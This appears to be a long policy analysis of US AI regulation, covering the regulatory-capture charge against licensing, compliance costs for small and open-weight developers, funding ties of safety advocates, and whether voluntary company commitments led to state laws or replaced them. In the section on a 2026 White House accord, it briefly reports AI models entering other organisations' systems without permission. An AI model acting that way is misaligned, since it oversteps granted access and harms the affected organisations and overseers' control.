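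Their other objection was that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control. If thousands of products run on one model, a security flaw in it affects all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and could sway users' opinions. Licensed companies would also have more power in policy debates, because they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

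The two objections are in slight tension, since it is hard to see how licensing that nobody can enforce would keep competitors out. Both could hold if honest start-ups obeyed the law while criminals ignored it, which is probably what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Even then, the law would reduce the number of people working on dangerous models, and those who broke it would be taking a legal risk.

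Advocates can also accept the estimate of a few years and still want the law. Someone who expects dangerous models soon might highly value three or four years of delay, because governments and researchers could use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits build and test leading models in the open. That might well uncover ordinary flaws faster, but it offers less protection against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can recall the model after release.

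### What compliance would cost large and small developers

If meeting the licence conditions cost every developer $5 million, whatever the size of its model, that would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million one. The larger company could easily absorb the expense, while the smaller one might give up. This is the first version of the charge in its simplest form, and it would be fair against a flat rule without exemptions.

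But Altman and Microsoft proposed to leave smaller models largely alone. The table shows what happens if the rule exempts training runs that cost less than $50 million. All the figures are invented.

| Cost of training run | Compliance cost with no exemption | Compliance cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $49 million | 10.2% | 0% |
| $51 million | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| $100 million | 5% | 5% |
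| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With the exemption, the small developer pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the large one. A developer just above the line bears the heaviest burden, almost 10 per cent of its training costs. OpenAI would worry most about a company like that, because it is big enough to challenge OpenAI soon. An exemption therefore removes most of the unfairness to start-ups but leaves incumbents some advantage. The burden is still manageable, since a company that can raise $51 million for training can probably raise $5 million more. Compliance hardly matters for a $1 billion training run, because the cost of training already keeps almost everyone out.

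Altman and Microsoft both hoped to replace a compute threshold with one based on capability. If training costs for language models fell as fast as those for Narayanan and Kapoor's image classifiers, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in a little over four years. A capability threshold would still cover that model, and its developer would face the 50 per cent burden that the exemption was meant to prevent. A fixed compute threshold would exempt the cheaper model, but it would also leave a dangerous capability unregulated. Regulators would have to choose between protecting small developers and covering dangerous models, or pay for small developers' tests.

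Compliance costs might be a heavier burden for developers of open-weight models than for others, even with an exemption. For example, two developers might each spend $100 million on training and $5 million on compliance. If one earns $150 million by selling access to its model, it spends about 3 per cent of its revenue on compliance. If the other gives the weights away and earns $20 million from support contracts, it spends 25 per cent.

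Some duties could also be impossible for a developer that publishes its model's weights. Microsoft's plan required a licence holder to keep monitoring its model after release, and Altman wanted an agency that could withdraw permission. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and switch it off, but it can't do either with copies that others run from published weights. Such a licence would amount to a ban on publishing for open-weight developers above the threshold. It would also hurt start-ups that build on free models, even though they wouldn't need a licence themselves.

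In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, "concentrating power in unsustainable ways." He wanted openness and wide consultation instead, and thought a society had to balance defending itself with giving its members the means to defend themselves. Howard and LeCun's complaint is stronger than the general one about start-ups, because no size threshold can resolve it for a developer that wants to publish a frontier model.

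A rule that helps OpenAI is not necessarily regulatory capture. As Scharre pointed out about Llama 2, people can easily strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public. If a model is dangerous enough, preventing the release of its weights serves the public even though it also helps OpenAI. Whether a licensing rule amounts to capture depends largely on how dangerous the models above the threshold are, and critics and advocates disagreed mainly about that danger.

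### Rules that would start with the next model

Other critics thought the companies wanted too little regulation. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, pointed to the "very, very delicate phrasing" of OpenAI's proposals. She said the company always added a qualifier, such as a capability threshold or a reference to artificial general intelligence, that excluded everything it was already selling. She argued that companies that see regulation coming support a mild version to head off a stronger one. Her institute wanted legislators not to trust the companies at all.

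People made this accusation as soon as Altman testified. *OpenAI's Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony* (Rowe, 2023) quoted the privacy expert Elizabeth Renieris, who wrote that a new agency "buys him lots of time." A Brookings commentary later called licensing "especially insufficient" if it covered only models above a certain scale. Even Montgomery, IBM's witness, told Welch that one danger of the debate was failing to hold companies accountable for the harm they were already causing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023), Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised legislators to ask how each company's suggestion would affect its profits.

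Some of these critics objected to any focus on existential risk. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that large technology companies were using to promote their products, according to Business Insider. On this view, the advocates did harm whenever they drew attention to extinction, because Congress would then spend less time on biased hiring software, copyright or jobs.

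The evidence for this second version of the charge is better than for the first. Altman told Hirono that his licensing proposal was not meant for current models. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also asked the European Union not to treat its general-purpose systems as high risk, so it had opposed strict rules on a product it was selling. But at the hearing Altman accepted some duties for current products, including labels and published test results. Blumenthal and Hawley, who heard him testify, proposed a framework that covered GPT-4 and facial recognition and would have let people sue, so his narrower request evidently had not distracted them from present products.

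A company could want no rules for its own products and heavy rules for later entrants. But Altman's proposed threshold would have applied mainly to OpenAI and its largest competitors, so it would have been a poor way to shut out small ones.

### What AI policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Kevin Wei and his colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out how the industry was influencing American policy. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and one was with a group. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics or researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four were with European and British experts. No interviewee was working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

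Wei showed each expert a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Wei and colleagues then counted the interviews in which each one came up:

- Agenda-setting (15 interviews), when companies steer attention towards some problems or solutions and away from others.
- Advocacy (13), which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners.
- Academic capture (10), when companies influence researchers through funding, computing power or promotion of those who already agree with them.
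- Information management (9), such as withholding facts about training data while publicising good uses of AI.
- Status (7), when officials defer to executives because of their expertise or fame.
- Media capture (7), when companies influence what journalists report.

Most of the experts feared that the industry would get weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors. One said that AI companies were not yet trying to protect their position through regulation because they had not made the technology profitable. Another thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run might cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer was more suspicious, saying that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

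The experts' worries about agenda-setting bear more directly on the safety advocates. One interviewee said that voluntary measures such as the White House commitments and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Advocates who treated those promises as the starting point for law were helping the companies set that agenda, even if they wanted the final law to be much stricter. Other interviewees complained about the stories companies told against regulation, above all that it would make the United States lose a race with China. Safety advocates had no part in those stories.

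Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against declaring that they had while the debate was ongoing. The study is small and relied partly on personal referrals. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works, and the table may have suggested answers to interviewees. Wei also had a stake in the subject because he held a technology and security policy fellowship at RAND, which reporters had just accused of being too close to AI companies. His three co-authors were at Harvard.

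### Funding and staff ties

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* examined the advocates' own connections in October 2023. It was about Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation funded more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped create. One fellow came to Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to CAIS, more than $15 million to RAND that year and $97 million to CSET since 2019, and it had funded Scharre's work at CNAS.

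The same people had ties to the companies. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on its board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had just joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

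Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that experts with this funding could help entrench monopolies by pushing for licensing. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, giving smaller developers an advantage. He said the grant to OpenAI was not an investment and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said it did not pursue particular policies or screen fellows for their beliefs about AI. Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document, however, that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic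 risks. Blumenthal's spokesman said the senator made his own decisions but would not say whether the fellow was working on his licensing plan.

These ties gave people a fair reason to ask questions, and advocates should have disclosed them prominently, but they do not show that the companies directed the advocates. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, yet Anthropic's Clark had publicly opposed licensing while researchers at RAND supported it. A critic can answer that a company may profit from a rule it dislikes, but that is a much weaker claim than that the company paid to get the rule.

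Politico also found that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people on 19 April 2023, four weeks before Altman testified. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document was not yet final. The email shows that at least one safety-minded researcher was promoting licensing in Congress without waiting for OpenAI to suggest it. But his request for secrecy was bound to look bad once a reporter had the email.

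In December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that companies were paying for congressional fellows more directly. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the money for six AI fellows placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and Horizon had added $150,000. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had come up with the programme. The association said that the companies could not choose the fellows or their offices, and a Senate aide blamed Congress for underfunding its own staff. Travis Moore, who founded a fellowship programme that no longer takes corporate money, argued that fellows who understand technology help legislators resist lobbyists.

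Later that month Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft Biden's executive order, including its reporting rules for AI developers, as summarised in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND replied that its job was to research important subjects and share the results. This fills a gap in the evidence about the order's origins, because it shows that researchers close to the safety movement had direct access to the White House and did not need a chief executive's endorsement.

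### Whether advocates fed the charge

Critics accused Altman of seeking regulatory capture before most advocates had endorsed anything he said. Marcus and Hawley raised the danger of capture at the hearing, and Rowe reported the same day that critics thought Altman was "pulling the ladder up behind himself." CAIS published its statement two weeks later, and Anderljung and colleagues published their paper in July. So advocates did not start the charge, and Altman would have faced it without them. The timing does not show whether they later made it more persuasive.

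In the remarks quoted here, Ng, Renieris, West and the Econlib writers blamed only the companies. Andreessen and R Street included advocates in the charge, as sincere people whom the companies could use. LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research, though neither Hinton nor Bengio worked for an AI company by then. Keeping away from Altman would not have spared advocates the criticism from these last three, because it was aimed at their views on extinction and open models, which they would have had to give up to avoid it.

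In one exchange, however, an advocate invited the charge by citing the companies' executives. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, challenged LeCun in October 2023 to answer the arguments that AI poses an existential risk. According to DailyAI, he listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the people who had made them, alongside Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and said that nobody could refute them with "snark and corporate lobbying alone." LeCun replied that those three executives were the ones doing the lobbying. In the text of his post reproduced in *Regulate Us!*, he added that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun could not have given the reply about lobbying if Tegmark had named only the scientists. The Institute had kept its distance from the companies in its March letter, so even advocates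 who did not rely on the companies could open themselves to the charge by citing them.

The frontier regulation paper was more open to this charge. Howard published his essay four days after OpenAI posted the paper, and largely in response to it. He objected to licensing itself, so he would probably have opposed the paper's proposals whoever had written them. But eight of its authors came from AI companies, which made it easy for less careful readers to see the paper as the industry's own plan, and Anderljung had himself warned that people would suspect ulterior motives.

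The charge persisted after OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024, which suggests that it did not depend on the companies' support for regulation. On 13 September, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, wrote to Matheny complaining that the executive order would "protect powerful and established AI companies" and that RAND had close ties to firms that benefited (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Matheny's role at Anthropic, the Horizon fellows and Open Philanthropy's grants.

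Much of the letter was about alleged censorship, and parts of the rest were wrong or strained. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its main funders were Moskovitz and Tuna. He counted McCauley's former seat on OpenAI's board as a link to the company, although she had lost it after voting to dismiss Altman. He did not mention that OpenAI had just opposed a safety bill. That December, Lovely noted that Cruz and JD Vance had adopted versions of a theory that critics on the left had popularized.

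SB 1047 was an unlikely means of regulatory capture by OpenAI, Google and Meta, since all three fought it. Their opposition rebuts the simpler accusation that advocates were serving the industry by backing safety bills, but it does not refute Howard's criticism of the bill. He argued that no developer can guarantee the safety of a raw model that others can retrain or prompt to do something else. A law can burden open-weight developers unfairly even if the largest companies dislike it too.

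The charge has persisted, which suggests that advocates would have gained less than their critics suppose by refusing to quote chief executives in 2023. Cruz built his case on money, jobs and board seats, which advocates could have disclosed earlier or given up. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The suspicion continued after that. When the heads of the leading laboratories called for new rules in July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported fears that the rules would entrench the biggest companies, because start-ups and open-source developers lacked the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process.

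## Whether voluntary commitments led to binding rules or replaced them

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried more about weak or absent regulation than about rules that shut out newcomers. A voluntary promise can help a company weaken or avoid regulation if legislators accept it in place of a law. The Biden administration wanted the commitments it secured from companies in July 2023 to lead to binding rules. In its text of the commitments, the White House described them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime." The companies intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force," according to the language Jones Day quoted.

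There are two opposite hypotheses about how voluntary commitments affect legislation. The floor hypothesis is that commitments set a minimum that law later adopts. The leading companies work out how to test and report on their models, legislators see that it can be done, and a law then requires every large developer to do it. The replacement hypothesis is that commitments relieve the pressure for a law, because legislators and the public feel that somebody has dealt with the problem and move on.

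The clause has no deadline, so the promises could run indefinitely if no regulation came. A weak law on the same issues would also end them, even where the promises were stricter. The text does not define "substantially the same issues" or specify whether a state law would count.

### How a promise can change the case for a law

An example with invented numbers shows how voluntary commitments could replace a binding rule. Suppose an industry causes 100 units of harm a year. A law would prevent 50 of them at a cost of 35, so legislators who compare the two figures pass it. Now suppose the companies first promise precautions that prevent 20 units. The law would then prevent only 30 more, which is less than its cost, so the legislators drop the bill. Harm is then 80 units a year instead of the 50 it would have been under the law.

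But the promise may also lower the law's cost, because companies that already run the tests have less to change and officials can copy methods that work. If the cost falls from 35 to 20, the law again does more good than it costs, and the legislators pass it. In this example, the promise replaces the law if it lowers the law's cost by less than 5, and leads to the law if it lowers the cost by more.

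Legislators can only act on what they believe the companies are doing. If the companies prevent 5 out of 100 units of harm but everyone believes they prevent 20, the bill still fails and 95 units of harm remain. Replacing binding rules with voluntary commitments is therefore most damaging when nobody checks whether the companies have kept their word.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled why a company would promise to restrain itself. Their model includes a company, activists who can boycott it, and sometimes a public regulator. Without a regulator, the company restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and activists benefit from its ability to do so. With an active regulator, the company restrains itself to preempt public regulation, and activists continue their boycott to make that regulation more likely. The journal version adds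 that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

The seven companies made their promises two months after senators of both parties had discussed a licensing agency, and this timing fits the model. Under the model, companies have less reason to restrain themselves once the threat of regulation fades, so advocates who welcome a promise still have reason to keep asking for a law. Delay in passing one matters a great deal to people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years.

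### Experiments on voluntary programmes

A model can show that companies have a motive to preempt regulation, but not that the tactic works. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments in environmental policy to test whether it does. They measured how three groups that demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded to voluntary programmes in which companies commit to limiting the environmental damage they do. The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation organisation, helped them reach the activists.

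Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The result for activists is the most awkward for AI safety advocates, because it suggests that people who care about a problem may still settle for a promise instead of stricter regulation.

The 2023 commitments nearly met the conditions for a strong effect. Fist observed at the time that the seven signatories included most organisations able to build a frontier model. The promises were also modest, since no company had to hold back a model that failed its tests.

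The comparison has other weaknesses. Participants in the experiments judged environmental programmes, and in 2023 most voters and officials were much less familiar with AI than with pollution. Legislators may also respond differently from participants after months of lobbying from several sides. The White House announced the AI commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, which may have sustained demand for a law. Scharre, Fist and Depp all continued to ask for more than promises in the days after the announcement. However, they were specialists speaking for publication, and the experiments are a better guide to people who follow the issue less closely.

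The study by Malhotra and colleagues makes it plausible that voluntary commitments took the place of binding rules on AI, but it can't show that this happened. They also said their study exposed limits to private regulation as a political strategy.

### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, the last of which was Apple, in July 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs external red-team tests or has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

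Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores depended a fair amount on judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the promises.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. IBM scored 53, and Apple came last with 13, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off date.

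Results varied widely from promise to promise:

- The promise to guard model weights did worst, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on it, Meta and Nvidia among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators.
- Bounties and similar rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. This surprised Wang and colleagues, because a bounty only works if people know about it.
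- Watermarking averaged 92 per cent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and got their points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84.
- All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, thanks to their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
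- The same two were the only companies whose red-team tests covered every kind of risk that the promise listed.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Only the promise on public reporting obliged a company to publish anything. A company might run an excellent programme against insider theft and refuse to describe it, since a description could help a thief. The low score on weights therefore tells us much less about how well the companies guard the weights than about how little outsiders can check.

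A zero on public reporting is more serious because the company had promised to publish this information. By the researchers' standards, OpenAI missed two of the seven indicators for that promise because it did not report its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. This may still not be a breach, since the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. The version that eight more companies signed in September covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

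The scores can also overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A full point also doesn't show that a company acted because of its promise. For example, OpenAI published a long safety report on GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised to publish such reports.

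The same difficulty affects the study's most striking pattern, which is that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum got the six highest scores. They averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged about 40. A small part of that gap is circular, because seven companies got a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and for most of them that body was the Forum. But that indicator is worth only about 3 percentage points, and the gap is more than 30.

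Forum members' higher scores probably owe more to selection than to the Forum's influence. The Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety, so its members were likely to have safety teams and published reports before they joined. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, only seven months before the scoring. The effect of membership also can't be separated from that of signing early, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, no better than many later signatories, but it is a poor test because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024. Scores from before July 2023 would help to show whether the Forum or the commitments changed what companies did, but Wang and colleagues did not calculate any.

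OpenAI's record also shows that a company can keep its promises and still oppose a law. OpenAI had the best score, yet it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, within the period the researchers covered. Google and Meta, which scored well above the average, opposed it too. A good record may even help a company resist a law, since it can tell legislators that it already does what they want, and OpenAI did cite its commitments when opposing SB 1047. That argument would have been harder to make for a company with Apple's score.

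### The executive order and the commitments

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the earliest evidence for the hypothesis that voluntary commitments led to binding rules. Nine months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) stated that the order had "built on the voluntary commitments" of the 15 companies that had signed before the order. The administration had an interest in presenting its AI policy as steady progress, but its officials also knew how they had drafted the order.

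The same announcement contains a hint that the voluntary commitments might become a lasting substitute for binding rules. The White House had called them "only a first step" in 2023. By July 2024, Congress had not passed an AI bill, and the White House welcomed Apple's signature as "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation."

Wang and colleagues pointed out that nobody undid the voluntary commitments when President Trump rescinded the order. The commitments therefore outlived the binding rule that officials had built on them. For advocates this was close to the worst outcome, because what survived depended on the companies' goodwill.

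### What California, New York and Illinois made binding

The view that voluntary commitments served as a floor for binding rules has more support at the state level. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's order. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

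Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they will identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The table lists the eight promises of 2023 beside the closest duties in the law.

| Promise of 2023 | Nearest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Red-team tests, with outside experts | Describe in the framework how the company tests for catastrophic risk and uses third parties; publish summaries of the results |
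| Sharing information with companies and governments | Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days; no duty to tell other companies |
| Guarding unreleased model weights | Describe in the framework how the company secures them against outsiders and insiders |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | None, though the state must accept incident reports from the public |
| Watermarks | None |
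| Public reports on new models | Publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Research on societal risks | None |
| AI for great problems such as cancer | None |

Four of the promises, those on testing, sharing information, security and public reporting, have recognisable successors in SB 53. These four include the three that most interested safety advocates. California dealt with watermarks in a separate law, SB 942, which Newsom had signed a year earlier.

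SB 53 covers fewer kinds of harm than the 2023 promises. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The promises also covered bias, discrimination and privacy. The law did little for critics such as West, who wanted legislators to concentrate on harm from current products.

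SB 53 is broader in other ways. The 2023 promises on testing and reporting applied only to major public releases. Under SB 53, large developers must also send summaries to the state of any catastrophic risk they find in models they use internally. The law covers companies that never signed the commitments, such as Elon Musk's xAI. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which the signatories had not promised to do.

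New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold and far less for the largest developers. The penalty is therefore more useful as a public finding of fault than as a financial deterrent.

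Illinois went further than either state on audits. Its law, SB 315, resembles the other two and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. No company had promised such audits in 2023. The signatories chose their own outside testers, and the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. But Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits, so Illinois enacted one of his proposals that the White House commitments had left out.

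These laws show that legislators could still act after the companies had made promises, but it is harder to show that the 2023 promises helped them. SB 53's main duty, to publish a safety framework and follow it, is not among the eight promises. Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 other companies promised to write similar frameworks. The legislature noted in its findings that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. This closely fits the floor hypothesis, except that the floor was mostly the later set of promises.

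If a law mainly requires companies to do what they have already chosen to do, a sceptic can argue that their promises may have set an upper limit on its requirements as well as a minimum. SB 53 does not state which tests a model must pass. Each company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Critics who distrusted responsible scaling policies had predicted something like this when they warned that the industry would have written the first draft of the rules.

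Sceptics understate what SB 53 changed. Since 2026, the state has been able to sue a company that ignores its own safety framework, whereas before the company risked only embarrassment. The company also can't drop the framework, because the law requires one. But SB 53 largely lets developers decide how safe their models should be, and their voluntary commitments gave legislators a reason not to require more. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, had already failed, so without company frameworks to copy, the legislature might have passed something stronger or nothing at all.

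### The White House accord of September 2026

At the federal level, the companies made a new set of promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

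1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
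4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The demand about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar failures during tests.

The accord itself gave no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, after a meeting with the task force, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January.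 Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 in the end | 6, without Microsoft or Amazon |
| When it applies | Mainly before major public releases | During training and deployment |
| What the company must achieve | Run tests, with no result required | Monitor models and ensure that they do not hack other systems |
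| Who checks | Outside experts help with tests; no auditor | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Who receives the findings | The public, in a report on each significant new model | The company's board |
| Weights, watermarks, bounties, research on societal risks | Promised | Outside the four layers |
| Deadlines | None for most promises | Two, for setting up the system |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |
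| Future law | In force until regulation; White House to seek legislation | Law "may make sense" over time |

The accord clearly improves on the 2023 promises in how compliance is checked. Wang and colleagues had identified the lack of any way to monitor those promises as their main design flaw, and an auditor with access to a company's systems could see much that public documents don't show. The deadlines also make it easy to see whether a company has at least hired an auditor. But the accord provides less public information, because the findings from its four layers of control go to the board. A researcher repeating the 2025 scoring study on the accord might be able to confirm that each company had an auditor, but very little about what the auditor found.

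The companies also have more control over the text than they did in 2023. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites press reports that Meta's chief executive proposed the accord to Trump and then drafted it. If those reports are right, the head of a company that would have to follow the rules wrote them, though the accord still includes Altman's idea of auditors from outside the company.

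The biggest change is in whether the government expected laws to follow. The Biden administration said in 2023 that the risks required new laws and that it would pursue them. The text of the accord announced by Trump, quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), goes no further than "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing."

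Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, and Trump's adviser David Sacks both welcomed it but interpreted it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start," while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's remark leaves room for a law, but an official who shared Sacks's view would see little need for one.

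By 2026 the order had also reversed, and the companies were promising something that at least one legislature had already required. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted that the accord's demands for internal controls and outside auditors already appeared in state rules and federal drafts. Illinois had made audits a legal duty in July, more than two months before the companies promised to hire auditors. The companies may have been preparing for a duty they could not avoid, or they may have hoped that Congress would see less reason to impose it nationwide. The published evidence does not show which.

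### Evidence that would decide between the hypotheses

The lack of a federal law more than three years after the first commitments is weak evidence that they replaced binding rules. Congress had also failed for years to regulate social media, as the senators complained in May 2023, and it might have done nothing about AI whatever the companies promised. The state laws are better evidence against the claim that voluntary promises stop legislators from acting at all, but such promises could still make the eventual law weaker.

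Comparing individual promises could help show whether they led to binding rules or replaced them. If legislators relied on promises instead of laws, they should have left alone the promises that companies visibly kept and made rules where companies had failed. If promises served as a floor, legislators should have written practices that were already common into law. California's SB 53 fits neither pattern well. It covered public reports, in which every company described its models' capabilities, and the security of model weights, for which most companies could show nothing. It left out bounties, on which half the companies scored zero. There were only eight promises, and the law was aimed at catastrophe, so the subject of a promise probably mattered more than how well companies had kept it.

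The records of legislators and their staff would be more informative. A draft bill that copied wording from the commitments would support the floor hypothesis, as would a sponsor's evidence that opponents dropped an objection because the companies already ran the tests. An email showing that committee staff shelved a bill because of the companies' voluntary commitments would support the replacement hypothesis. Such records rarely become public at the time, which is one reason both hypotheses have lasted.

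Researchers could also repeat the environmental experiments on AI policy. They could ask one group of voters, legislative staff and safety advocates about a licensing law without mentioning any promises, describe the 2023 commitments to a second group, and give a third group both the commitments and the 53 per cent average score. If support for the law fell in the second group and recovered in the third, replacement would depend on people not knowing how well companies had kept their commitments, and advocates could counter it by publishing scores. If support stayed low in the third group, publishing scores alone would not be enough, and praising a promise as a first step would reduce support for binding rules.

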